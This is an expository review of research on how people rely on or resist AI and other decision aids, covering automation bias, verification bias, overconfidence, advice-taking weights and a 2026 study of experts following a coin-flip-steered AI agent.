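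An earlier study with the same task, *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025), helps to separate these possibilities. In one experiment, 99 online participants decided which patients should get the working drug. In another, 170 psychology students did the same with the useless one. Participants were randomly given a tight or an ample budget, though both were large enough to treat every patient. Those with a tight budget gave the drug to fewer of the less sensitive patients and rated it as less effective for them. In the statistical model for the student experiment, the number of patients treated accounted for about 62% of the budget's effect on these ratings, and the remaining effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

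The label affected how participants judged the outcomes as well as which outcomes they saw. Online participants with an ample budget treated the two groups at similar rates, so they saw much the same outcomes for both, but they still rated the drug as more effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive.

### Bias or reasonable deference

Vinas, Blanco and Matute suggest, more charitably, that the physicians could have been responding sensibly to uncertainty when they followed the AI. Doctors learn to work within tested classification systems and protocols, and not to challenge them without a strong reason. Nobody told the physicians whether the AI had been tested, and they may have assumed that it had. They also had no clinical knowledge to set against its labels, because the disease and the drug were invented. The researchers accept that their experiments cannot fully distinguish this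 explanation from bias, but argue that the physicians should at least have based their ratings more on the recoveries they saw.

How much the recoveries should have changed a physician's mind depends on what she took the labels to mean. Suppose she began 90% sure of the labels and took them to mean that 80% of "highly sensitive" patients and 60% of "lowly sensitive" patients would recover with the drug. On average, 19 of 27 highly sensitive patients and 12 of 17 lowly sensitive patients recovered with the working drug. These outcomes are only about three times as likely if the true rate is 70% in both groups as they are under the rates she expected, so she should still be about 75% sure of the labels after all 60 patients. If she took the labels to mean 90% and 50% instead, the same outcomes are about 240 times as likely under equal rates, and her confidence should fall to about 4%.

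The instructions did not specify how much more likely some patients were than others to improve with the drug, so a physician could reasonably have kept believing in a modest difference. The two ratings of the working drug differed by 18.5 points, which is about the size of difference that the evidence could not rule out.

The ratings of the useless drug are harder to defend. Across both groups, the average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and 70% of patients recovered whether treated or not. With these numbers, the 95% interval for the drug's effect runs from about -24 to +24 points, so the ratings of 47.2 and 67.6 are far outside it. Ambiguity in the scale may explain part of the error, but deference to the AI explains little of it, because the labels predicted which patients would respond better and, according to the instructions, nobody had proved the drug effective.

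There is also some evidence against deliberate deference. In the working-drug experiment, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. If they were consciously deferring to it, those who rated it as more reliable should have treated the two groups more differently, but they did not. This evidence is weak because it depends on a single question answered after the task.

A decisive experiment would need to prevent physicians' choices from affecting which outcomes they see. A computer could assign the drug at random, so that every physician saw equal numbers of treated and untreated patients under each label. The researchers could tell some physicians that the AI had passed careful testing and others that it was experimental. If physicians defer to the AI reasonably, the outcomes should influence the second group more. The experiment would also need to give some physicians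 true labels, which Vinas and colleagues have not yet tried. If physicians gave the same ratings whether the labels were true or false, they would have learned nothing about the labels from the outcomes. Asking physicians how many of 100 new patients would recover with the drug, and how many without it, would remove the ambiguity of the effectiveness scale.

### When the doctor sees an outcome only if she acts

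The physicians in these experiments learned what happened to every patient, including those they did not treat. In practice, a doctor who decides against a biopsy may never find out whether the program was right about that patient. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, built a mathematical model of what this does to her opinion of the machine. In the model, the machine is either better or worse than the doctor, and she does not know which. Her belief b is the probability she gives to its being better. The same steps repeat for every patient:

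1. The doctor forms her own opinion, positive or negative, and sees the machine's output, which is also positive or negative.
2. She combines the two to estimate the probability of disease, giving the machine more weight the higher b is.
3. She acts, for example by ordering a biopsy, if that probability reaches a threshold r.
4. If she acts, she learns whether the machine was right and revises b by Bayes' rule. If she does not act, b stays the same.

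De Véricourt and Gurkan call the last step a verification bias, because the doctor learns only from the cases she verifies.

Suppose the doctor correctly classifies 80% of patients with cancer and 80% of those without it. A better machine would get 90% of each group right, and a worse one 70%. One patient in ten has cancer, and she orders a biopsy if the chance of cancer is at least 10%. With these numbers, whenever she and the machine disagree, she should follow the machine if b is above 50% and herself if it is below. (With other numbers there can be a middle range of beliefs in which she acts only if both are positive, or if either is.)

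Each biopsy that shows the machine was right multiplies her odds that it is better by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and each one that shows it was wrong multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or one third. The table shows her belief over seven patients, starting from 60%.

| Patient | Doctor | Machine | Biopsy result | Belief that the machine is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | Positive | Cancer | 66% |
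| 2 | Positive | Negative | No biopsy | 66% |
| 3 | Negative | Positive | No cancer | 39% |
| 4 | Positive | Negative | No cancer | 45% |
| 5 | Negative | Positive | No biopsy | 45% |
| 6 | Positive | Positive | Cancer | 52% |
| 7 | Negative | Positive | No cancer | 26% |

She follows the machine for the first three patients, loses trust in it after a false alarm, and relies on her own judgment until patient 6 restores her trust. Another false alarm then lowers her trust again.

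If the machine is in fact better, this cycle can go on for ever. While the doctor follows the machine, she orders biopsies only for the patients it flags. Out of 100 patients, it flags nine with cancer and nine without, so half of the biopsies show it to be wrong, and each error lowers her belief in it by more than four successes raise it. Eventually she stops following it and orders biopsies for the patients she suspects. The machine is right about 90% of them, so her belief rises again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the cycle never ends if the machine is better and the condition is rare enough, which with the accuracies in this example means found in less than about 33% of patients.

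A doctor can also settle on a false belief if the machine is worse than she is and the condition is common. Suppose 70% of patients have the condition and she acts when its probability is at least 70%. While she follows the worse machine, it flags 58 of every 100 patients, and 49 of them have the condition. She sees 49 successes and nine errors, which multiply her odds that the machine is better by about 11. She never learns that it missed the condition in 21 others, so she may become permanently convinced that it is better than she is. But an early run of false alarms could lead her to rely on herself, and she would then see more of the machine's mistakes and might reach the right conclusion. In this example, the false belief can become permanent when more than about 65% of patients have the condition. Between 33% and 65%, she eventually learns whether the machine is better or worse than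 she is.

### Overriding a machine without distrusting it

Neither failure requires distrust of machines. The doctor interprets every biopsy correctly, and she would end up in the same endless cycle even if she began 99% sure that the machine was better. In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), de Véricourt notes that when people override algorithms, this is usually attributed to an intrinsic mistrust of them, and argues that mistrust may not be the only reason. Someone who saw the doctor overrule a better machine year after year could easily mistake her behaviour for stubbornness.

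If distrust leads the doctor to give the machine's mistakes too much weight, she may reject a better machine for good instead of hesitating. In the cancer example, de Véricourt and Gurkan's formula implies that this happens once she gives its mistakes slightly more than twice the proper weight.

The doctor's one error is to learn nothing from patients who have no biopsy. The better machine leaves 82 of every 100 patients unflagged and the worse one only 66, so each unflagged patient is weak evidence that the machine is the better one. Over many patients, this evidence outweighs the false alarms. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that the doctor always learns the truth if she takes full account of unverified cases, or if she finds out in every case whether the machine was right. Taking partial account of unverified cases can be enough. In this example, she needs to give them about 43% of their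 proper weight.

These theorems describe an idealised doctor who knows how common the condition is and how accurate a better or worse machine would be. Real doctors know less, but they get some evidence that the doctor in the model never does, because some of the cancers that they and the machine miss come to light later. The experiments with the false labels suggest that the model may also be too optimistic about its remedy, since the physicians in them saw every outcome and still misjudged both the labels and the drug.

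### Judging a machine by how often it agrees

People form an opinion of a machine even if they never see an outcome. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 online workers to predict whether people who had been on a speed date wanted to meet their date again. For each of 30 dates, participants gave an answer, saw a model's prediction and could then revise their answer, but they never learned whether their answer or the model's was correct.

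The first 20 questions were ones that people in a pilot study had answered confidently and mostly agreed on. Each participant saw one of three models, which gave the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these questions. All three models were right on 14 of the 20. On the last ten questions, the models made identical predictions, but participants who had seen more agreement switched to the model's answer more often. The difference between the groups with the most and least agreement was moderate (d = 0.49). Participants who had seen more agreement also thought their model was more accurate, and they followed it more whether it was right or wrong.

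The majority had been confidently wrong on six of the first 20 questions. The model that always agreed with them repeated all six mistakes. The model with 40% agreement answered all six correctly, but it also contradicted the majority on six questions they had right. People later followed this model least, although it could have revealed the most mistakes to them.

Whether agreement is a good guide to accuracy depends on how often the person is right. For yes-or-no questions on which the person's errors and the machine's are unrelated,

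share of agreement = a · m + (1 − a) · (1 − m)

Here a is the person's accuracy and m is the machine's. If the person is always right, the rate of agreement equals the machine's accuracy. If she is guessing, they will agree half the time however good the machine is. If she and the machine tend to make the same mistakes, frequent agreement will make the machine look more accurate than it is.

The formula may explain why a later experiment found only a small effect. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 493 people who predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. The researchers had the model give the participant's own answer on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. This had little effect on how much participants later relied on the model. Participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases,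 so agreement there was almost no evidence of the model's accuracy, and ignoring it was reasonable. But the experiment also differed from Lu and Yin's in other ways, such as showing participants the model's probabilities and telling them that these were well calibrated.

Participants who never learned the outcomes became more confident in their own predictions when the model agreed with them more often. The researchers detected no such effect among those who did learn the outcomes.

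Even a single figure for a machine's accuracy can lead people to stop judging it by how often it agrees with them. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 questions that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Participants' reliance on the model then depended mainly on that figure, and earlier agreement no longer had a consistent effect. Fogliato and colleagues found that showing people the outcomes of individual cases reduced reliance. Among participants whose model had rarely agreed with them, final answers matched its predictions in 66% of later cases if they had seen outcomes and 76% if they had not. Relying less on a model helps only if people reject its predictions when it is wrong.

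### Meeting the machine's failures in training

People who see outcomes may still never see a good machine fail. A program that is wrong on 2% of cases has about a two-in-three chance of making no mistakes in 20 training cases. Trainers can warn people that the program sometimes fails, or arrange for them to experience a failure. Trattner cites a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them.

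Trattner's formula for estimated reliability suggests one reason. Suppose a hospital tells two doctors that a program is right 90% of the time, and both give this statement the weight of 10 cases. In training, one sees 20 correct outputs, while the other sees 16 correct outputs and four planted errors. Their estimates after training are 97% and 83%. If the program then gets the next 40 cases right, the estimates rise to 99% and 93%. By then, the hospital's warning about errors barely lowers the estimate of the doctor who never saw one. The planted errors affect the other doctor's estimate for longer, but their effect also fades unless she sees more of them.

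A doctor who has stopped checking the program's answers will count the errors she misses as successes, so her estimate of its accuracy will rise further and she will have even less reason to check. Planted errors can interrupt this process because the trainer points them out. But if there are too many, people may learn to override a program that is nearly always right. Four planted errors in 20 cases, for example, is ten times the error rate of a program that is wrong in 2% of cases.

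The kind of error matters as well as the number. The biased system in the tissue experiments failed only on samples with 40% dark cells. Someone whose training included failures on other samples would have learned to be suspicious of the system, but not which samples to check.

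## Overconfidence: rating one's own answer too highly to change it

A user may check the machine carefully and know its record, yet keep a wrong answer because she is too sure of it. Psychologists use "overconfidence" for three different errors, which Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, set out to separate. Take a trainee who reads 20 scans:

- Overestimation: she thinks she got 16 right when she got 12.
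- Overplacement: she thinks she came third in a class of ten when she came seventh.
- Overprecision: she is 95% sure of each diagnosis in a group of which only 70% are right.

These errors do not always go together. Moore and Healy report that on difficult tasks, people overestimate their own scores but wrongly believe that they did worse than others. On easy tasks, people underestimate their scores but wrongly believe that they did better than others. Moore and Healy argue that this happens because people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less, so they fill the gaps with what they expected.

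Suppose the trainee at first expects everyone to get 14 scans right, but the scans are hard and everyone gets 10. She notices some of the difficulty and guesses 12 for herself and 13 for the others. She has overestimated her score and also placed herself below average, and neither mistake comes from vanity.

Overprecision should do the most to block learning from a contradiction, because a contradiction concerns a single case. Suppose a trainee gives an answer that deserves 70% confidence, and a machine gives the opposite answer. The machine is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, and its errors are unrelated to hers. Her odds of being right should fall from 7:3 to 7:12, or 37%, so she should switch. If she is 95% sure of her answer, the odds fall only from 19:1 to 19:4, or 83%, so she keeps it and concludes that the machine was wrong.

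Overestimation can also keep a trainee from changing her answer if she compares her general record with the program's. It overlaps with overprecision in practice, since someone who is 90% sure of each of 20 diagnoses will usually expect to get about 18 right. Overplacement should matter less, because a trainee who wrongly thinks she is the best in her class has not compared herself with the program. Moore and Healy found overprecision the most persistent of the three errors.

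### How far people move towards advice

The usual measure is again the weight of advice, the share of the way to the advice that a person moves. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, showed them another student's estimate for each and let them answer again. One question was when the Suez Canal opened. A student who first says 1905, sees the estimate 1830 and settles on 1885 has given the advice this weight:

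(1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = 0.27

The canal opened in 1869, so her error falls from 36 years to 16. The midpoint of the two estimates would have been less than two years off.

The average weight in the experiment was also 0.27. The advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised, so a weight near 0.5 would have been reasonable, but 28 of the 30 students averaged less than that. Using the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weights averaged 0.44. Advice still reduced the average error from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced it by only another one to three years.

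Giving advice too little weight matters more in a diagnosis than in a numerical estimate, because a physician cannot choose a midpoint between disease and no disease. If she puts the chance of disease at 30% and a machine's estimate is 80%, giving that estimate a weight of 0.27 moves her to about 44%, and she keeps her answer. With a weight of 0.5, she would reach 55% and switch.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, which they called egocentric discounting. *Seeking advice* describes this as the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 17,296 people, found that they moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it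 suggested high quality.

Even 48% may be too little. If two estimates have unrelated errors and neither is consistently too high or too low, the best weight on the advice is

s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the typical size of the person's own error and a is the adviser's. When the adviser's typical error is half the person's, the best weight is 0.8. Someone who gives an expert equal weight is therefore discounting the expert, as *Context of advice* points out.

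The size of the disagreement also matters. In a second experiment with 48 students, Yaniv chose advice that was near the student's first estimate, at a middle distance or far away. The more knowledgeable half gave near advice a weight of 0.33 and far advice 0.17. The less knowledgeable half gave weights between 0.44 and 0.53, with no clear trend. The more knowledgeable students thus gave the least weight to the advice that, if right, would have exposed their largest mistakes. This can be sensible, since an estimate far from that of a well-informed person is more likely to be wrong.

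### Why people favour their own estimate

Yaniv and Kleinberger say people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's reasons. The student knows why she said 1905 (perhaps she remembers an old photograph of the canal), but she doesn't know why the adviser said 1830. If so, people who know more, and so have more reasons, should discount advice more. In Yaniv's first experiment, the more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less accurate half 0.33.

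Anchoring could produce the same behaviour without any reasons, if the first estimate draws the second towards it. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, describes an experiment where people estimated credit scores over 30 rounds with advice from an AI. They learned to use the advice, but their attachment to their first impression rarely disappeared. *Decision-making for a social world* reports a study of calorie estimates in which some participants could not form an opinion before seeing other people's. These participants weighted the opinions they saw without bias and were more accurate than participants who could form their own. Neither result separates anchoring from access to reasons, because someone without a first estimate lacks both a number and the reasons for it. Such a person also has no answer of their own for the advice to correct.

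A third possibility is that people overrate themselves. Yaniv doubts that self-flattery explains the discounting, because students who knew less gave advice more weight. But people can judge fairly well who knows more and still all be overconfident. In his first experiment, both the more and the less knowledgeable halves of the students would have been slightly more accurate if they had given advice more weight. People's access to their own reasons may even cause them to overrate their opinions, by making those opinions seem better supported than they are.

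People also ask for advice less often when they are confident in their own ability, according to earlier research cited in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025). In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people tried to identify which of three baseball players had won an annual award. The researchers told them that choosing the player whose team finished highest would be right about 75% of the time. Those who knew more about baseball used the rule less, did worse and were more confident. Both findings are correlations, and the second could be explained by baseball fans disliking formulas. A stronger test is to lower people's confidence and see whether they use the machine more.

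### Trying to lower people's confidence

Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tried this in three experiments. Participants played a lawyer predicting whether potential jurors thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. The "jurors" were real survey respondents, and participants saw each one's age, political party, drinking, religious attendance and view of premarital sex. They could also click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction. They knew the equation had been right on 77% of the cases used to build it. It was right on 74% of new cases.

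In the first experiment, with 114 students, those with access to the equation opened it for only 30% to 43% of the jurors in the final test. Their average confidence was about 76%, but they got 65% right, compared with 61% to 62% for students without the equation. They would have scored higher by copying the equation's answer every time.

Sieck and Arkes then asked the students how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Those who had received no feedback estimated 61%, but the true figure was about 24%. Those who had learned the right answer after each of 120 practice cases estimated 49%, when they had been right about 25% of the time.

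The researchers tried several kinds of feedback before one worked:

| Participants | Feedback | Overconfidence in the final test | Use of the equation in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 students | The right answer after each practice case | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| 148 paid participants | Right answers, plus graphs of confidence and accuracy | No detectable change | No detectable change |
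| The same 148 | Right answers, plus prompts to think about disagreements with the equation | No detectable change | Opened for about 44% of jurors, against 28% without prompts |
| 75 students | A graph, plus questions about it that they answered from memory | 6 points, against 10 without feedback | Opened for 68% of jurors, against 48% without feedback |

In the last experiment, students had to recall their average confidence and accuracy, then state how much they should adjust their confidence. This raised their accuracy in the final test from 64% to 68%. Sieck and Arkes conclude that overconfidence is one reason people neglect decision aids.

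The evidence is less direct than that conclusion suggests, because average confidence in the final test was 74% with or without the feedback. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed because accuracy rose. Sieck and Arkes had expected that confidence might not fall. The equation displayed its own probability, which averaged about 75% and could pull people's ratings towards it. In a separate check without the equation, the feedback lowered confidence from 74.6% to 71.1%, which was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.039). The link between lower confidence and greater use of the equation therefore depends on combining results from two groups of people.

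The feedback may also have worked by correcting overestimation. A student who learns that she gets about 60% right can compare that with the equation's 77% and decide to consult it, even if each new juror still seems easy to read. The prompts in the second experiment increased use without any measured fall in overconfidence, perhaps because they made people more familiar with the equation. Overconfidence is a plausible cause of neglect, but people can start using a machine more without becoming less confident.

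### People who overestimate their own scores

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju studied overestimation with 249 online participants, who answered multiple-choice logical reasoning questions. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each round. After each round, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

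People who overestimated their first-round score adopted the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who judged their score correctly and 50% for those who underestimated it. Final accuracy was 45% for the overestimators, 61% for those who judged correctly and 72% for the underestimators. The researchers conclude that overestimation leads to under-reliance on the AI.

When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, overestimators kept their answer 27% of the time on average, compared with 67% for underestimators. Stubbornness therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because overestimators were poor at judging which advice to reject as well as slow to accept it.

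The method of sorting people also produces part of the result. Suppose everyone guesses a score of four out of six. Those who rejected good advice score lower, so they count as overestimators even though they rated themselves the same as everyone else. Overestimation can lead to under-reliance, but under-reliance can also make people appear to overestimate themselves.

About half of the participants received a tutorial between the two rounds. It had four questions, and after each one it showed the right answer and explained the participant's mistake if they had made one. The AI gave wrong advice on two of the four. The table shows how participants with inaccurate estimates in the first round changed after the tutorial.

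| First-round estimate | Switched to the AI's answer in disagreements | Right in disagreements | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high (50 people) | 31% before, 36% after | 27% before, 41% after | 46% before, 51% after |
| Too low (37 people) | 47% before, 48% after | 68% before, 44% after | 73% before, 55% after |

The average error in people's estimates of their own score fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Overestimators seemed to benefit, although none of their gains in the table met the researchers' strict threshold for significance (p < 0.0125). Underestimators did clearly worse. The researchers suggest that the tutorial taught underestimators that they were better than they had thought and that the AI was fallible, which led them to overrate themselves or turn against the AI.

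Chance is a simpler explanation for much of this, because a score on six questions depends heavily on luck. People who were unlucky in the first round were more likely to be classed as overestimators and to improve in the next, while lucky people were more likely to be classed as underestimators and to do worse. The two groups' accuracy converged, as it would if chance were the cause. The underestimators also followed the AI as often as before, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had turned against it. Even the improvement in self-assessment is uncertain, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, so the average error would probably have shrunk anyway.

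The researchers compared each of these groups only with its own earlier results. In the second round as a whole, accuracy did not differ significantly between participants with and without the tutorial (p = 0.122). The experiment therefore does not establish that better self-assessment improves reliance, or that the tutorial harmed people who had underrated themselves.

### Keeping an answer but doubting it

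A person who rejects advice may still become less sure of herself. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment that Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Its 440 participants each had a short conversation with another player, decided how much money to give that player and predicted how much they would receive. They rated their confidence, saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, then made a final prediction and rated their confidence again. The researchers had set the estimate above or below each person's own prediction, and no AI had analysed the conversation.

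Confidence was lower after the advice, and it fell most among people who rejected it. Correct updating would often produce this pattern, so it need not mean that people were underconfident. Suppose a machine that is right 70% of the time contradicts two people on a yes-or-no question. One is 80% sure and should keep her answer, but her confidence should drop to 63%. The other is 60% sure and should switch, ending 61% sure of his new answer, so his confidence barely changes.

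This calculation is only an analogy, because the experiment asked for amounts of money. The experiment also had no group without advice, so some of the fall in confidence might have occurred because people rated their confidence twice. Even so, the calculation shows a weakness in studies that record only switching. They would count someone who went from 80% to 63% as unmoved, although she might be more willing to reconsider when she meets a similar case.

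Soleimanof and Neufeld also compared people's confidence with their accuracy. Where the two matched well, 48% of people with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Where they matched poorly, confidence made less difference. So confident people tend to resist advice even when their confidence is well founded, and in that case they are often right to resist it.

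### Confident mistakes that people correct more readily

In 2001, Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe had people answer general-knowledge questions and rate their confidence, told them the right answers and tested them again. People corrected confident errors more often than hesitant ones, which psychologists call the hypercorrection effect. This suggests that confidence does not only make people resist correction. The simple learning rule also predicts the effect, since a confident mistake produces a larger error to learn from.

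One explanation is surprise. In a later experiment, Butterfield and Metcalfe found that people who were also listening for faint tones missed more of them when the feedback contradicted a confident answer, which suggests the feedback had captured their attention. Another explanation is that people tend to be confident about subjects they know well, so the right answer may already be familiar. Metcalfe and Bridgid Finn reported in 2011 that people who had made a confident error were more likely to choose the right answer on a second attempt, before they had been told it.

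The effect seems to contradict the evidence that confident people reject advice. A natural reconciliation is that confidence makes people less likely to accept a correction but more likely to remember it once they do:

chance of learning = chance of accepting the correction × chance of retaining it once accepted

Suppose an unsure trainee accepts 70% of a machine's corrections and remembers half of those, while a confident trainee accepts 30% and remembers 80% of those. The unsure trainee learns from 35% of her corrected mistakes and the confident one from 24%. If the corrections instead come from biopsies, and both trainees accept 95% of them, the unsure trainee learns from 48% and the confident one from 76%. Confidence would therefore hinder learning from a machine but help learning from an authoritative result.

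Evidence for the first half of this account is mixed. Soleimanof and Neufeld's results support it, but in the experiment with photographs of faces, people who had been almost certain moved further after a contradiction than people who had been unsure. The second half also needs qualification. Andrew Butler and colleagues found in 2011 that the hypercorrection effect lasted for a week, but that people who had forgotten the right answer were more likely to return to their old one if they had held it confidently. If knowledge produces the effect, confidence without knowledge may not help retention, and the people of most concern, who know little but think they know a lot, would not benefit.

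The largest difficulty is that the hypercorrection experiments tested people on questions they had already answered, not on new cases. In Sieck and Arkes's first experiment, students without the equation received 120 authoritative corrections, but their accuracy on new jurors was 62%, compared with 61% for those who had received none. When cases are uncertain, a confident prediction can be sound and still turn out wrong. Someone who is rightly 80% sure should be wrong one time in five, so a surprise gives her little indication of what to change.

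None of these experiments measured both parts of the account in the same people. A proper test would record people's confidence in their answers before contradicting them, vary whether the correction came from a fallible machine or a confirmed outcome, and then test them on new cases without help. If the account is right, confident people should learn less than unsure people from the machine but more from the confirmed outcome.

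### When to keep one's own answer

A person has good reason to resist a program's advice when she has relevant information that the program lacks. Suppose a program is given only today's scan and puts the chance that a nodule is malignant at 80%. The doctor also has a scan from several years ago in which the nodule was the same size. If such stability is 20 times as common among benign nodules as among malignant ones, the odds of malignancy fall from 4:1 to 1:5, a probability of about 17%. She should keep her diagnosis of "benign", even if the program has an excellent record on single scans.

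Even without such information, some caution towards advice can be reasonable. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people in advice experiments would earn more if they trusted advice more, but that they bring habits from a world in which too much trust can be very harmful. A machine may also indicate that its answer is uncertain, which is a sensible reason to discount the answer if the indication is accurate.

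People can easily mistake a strong impression for private information. Some of the participants who overruled Sieck and Arkes's equation wrote that they had trusted their gut feeling, although the equation had every fact about the jurors that they had. The radiologists who gave an AI a quarter of the weight it deserved had a better reason to favor their own judgment when they could read the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, but not when they saw only the X-ray.

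The best check for overconfidence is a person's record in the cases where she overruled the machine. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so if a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally harmful, overruling the machine helps only if she is right more than half the time she does it. Her overall accuracy can be high even when this record is poor, because it includes the easy cases on which she and the machine agree.

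## How machine help makes people overrate what they know

People can also become overconfident by accepting the machine's answers. A trainee who adopts a program's diagnosis may come to think she knew it herself, or take credit for a score that the program largely produced, and so see no mistake to learn from.

### Taking credit for the machine's work

Suppose a trainee classifies 60% of scans correctly alone and 90% when she copies a program's answers. How she rates her own skill depends on how much of the 30-point gain she credits to herself:

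believed skill = u + λ · (w − u)

Here u is her accuracy alone, w is her accuracy with the program, and λ is the share of the gain she takes credit for. If λ is 0, she correctly believes she would get 60% right alone. If λ is 0.5, she believes she would get 75%.

The mistake can also make her rely too little on another machine. Suppose she moves to a hospital whose program is right on 70% of yes-or-no cases and makes errors unrelated to hers. When it contradicts her, she has a 39% chance of being right, so she should switch. But if copying the first machine has led her to think her own accuracy is 75%, she will put that chance at 56% and keep her answer.

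Automation bias and overconfidence can occur together, even though automation bias leads people to follow the machine and overconfidence can lead them to overrule it. This is because people can be too sure of an answer wherever it came from. A trainee may barely look at a scan, adopt the program's diagnosis and then be far too certain that it is right.

### People who stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found both problems in the same participants. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen details that online texts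 rarely mention, and the model got them wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. In the second experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% with it.

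The other three experiments also tested whether money made people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With confidence ratings (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
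| With confidence ratings (812 people) | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| With reminders of the payments (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| With reminders of the payments (843 people) | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI answer shown automatically (853 people) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the groups with no money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. People therefore lost about two thirds of the right answers they would have given alone, in addition to filling gaps in their knowledge with wrong ones.

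Only one experiment measured confidence. When no money was at stake, people without the AI had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100, close to the 28% of questions they got right. People with the AI had an average confidence of 75.9 but got only 10% right. They consulted the AI on an average of 5.4 of the six questions. Many of them must have followed its wrong answers and been far too confident in them.

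Money helped a little in the experiment with reminders. People with money at stake consulted the AI on 4.5 questions on average instead of 5.3, declined to answer more often and got more right. But those with access to the AI still lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, judging by the percentages in the table, while people without it lost about 3 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to the AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but none of the three experiments supported this.

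### Whether the confidence was unreasonable

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation, because the machine's advice was usually wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people could have known about the machine, and participants never saw the model's name. When the researchers gave the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to assistants of that quality had some reason to expect a correct answer. The experiments clearly show that people become more confident when a machine supplies an answer, but they show less clearly that this is irrational. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the AI is usually right.

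They suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings also fit a simpler explanation, that the threshold stays the same and more answers pass it. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering paid on average whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Those who had both the AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, so by their own estimate they were usually right to answer. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare people who are equally confident with and without the AI. If the threshold has fallen, those with the AI should still say "I don't know" less often.

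The experiments also don't show where the confidence came from. Participants answered the question "How confident are you about your answer?", and a person might reply "76" because she thinks she knows the film or because she trusts the AI's answer. She has mistaken the machine's output for her own knowledge only in the first case.

### Experts who followed a coin flip

Experts, too, lose sight of a machine's influence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, the company that also produced the study. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter.

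The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to extend or end an advisory service for its members. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four technical decisions they faced, each with two defensible options. For example, the analysts could measure output by yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, and count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

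For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had instructions to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

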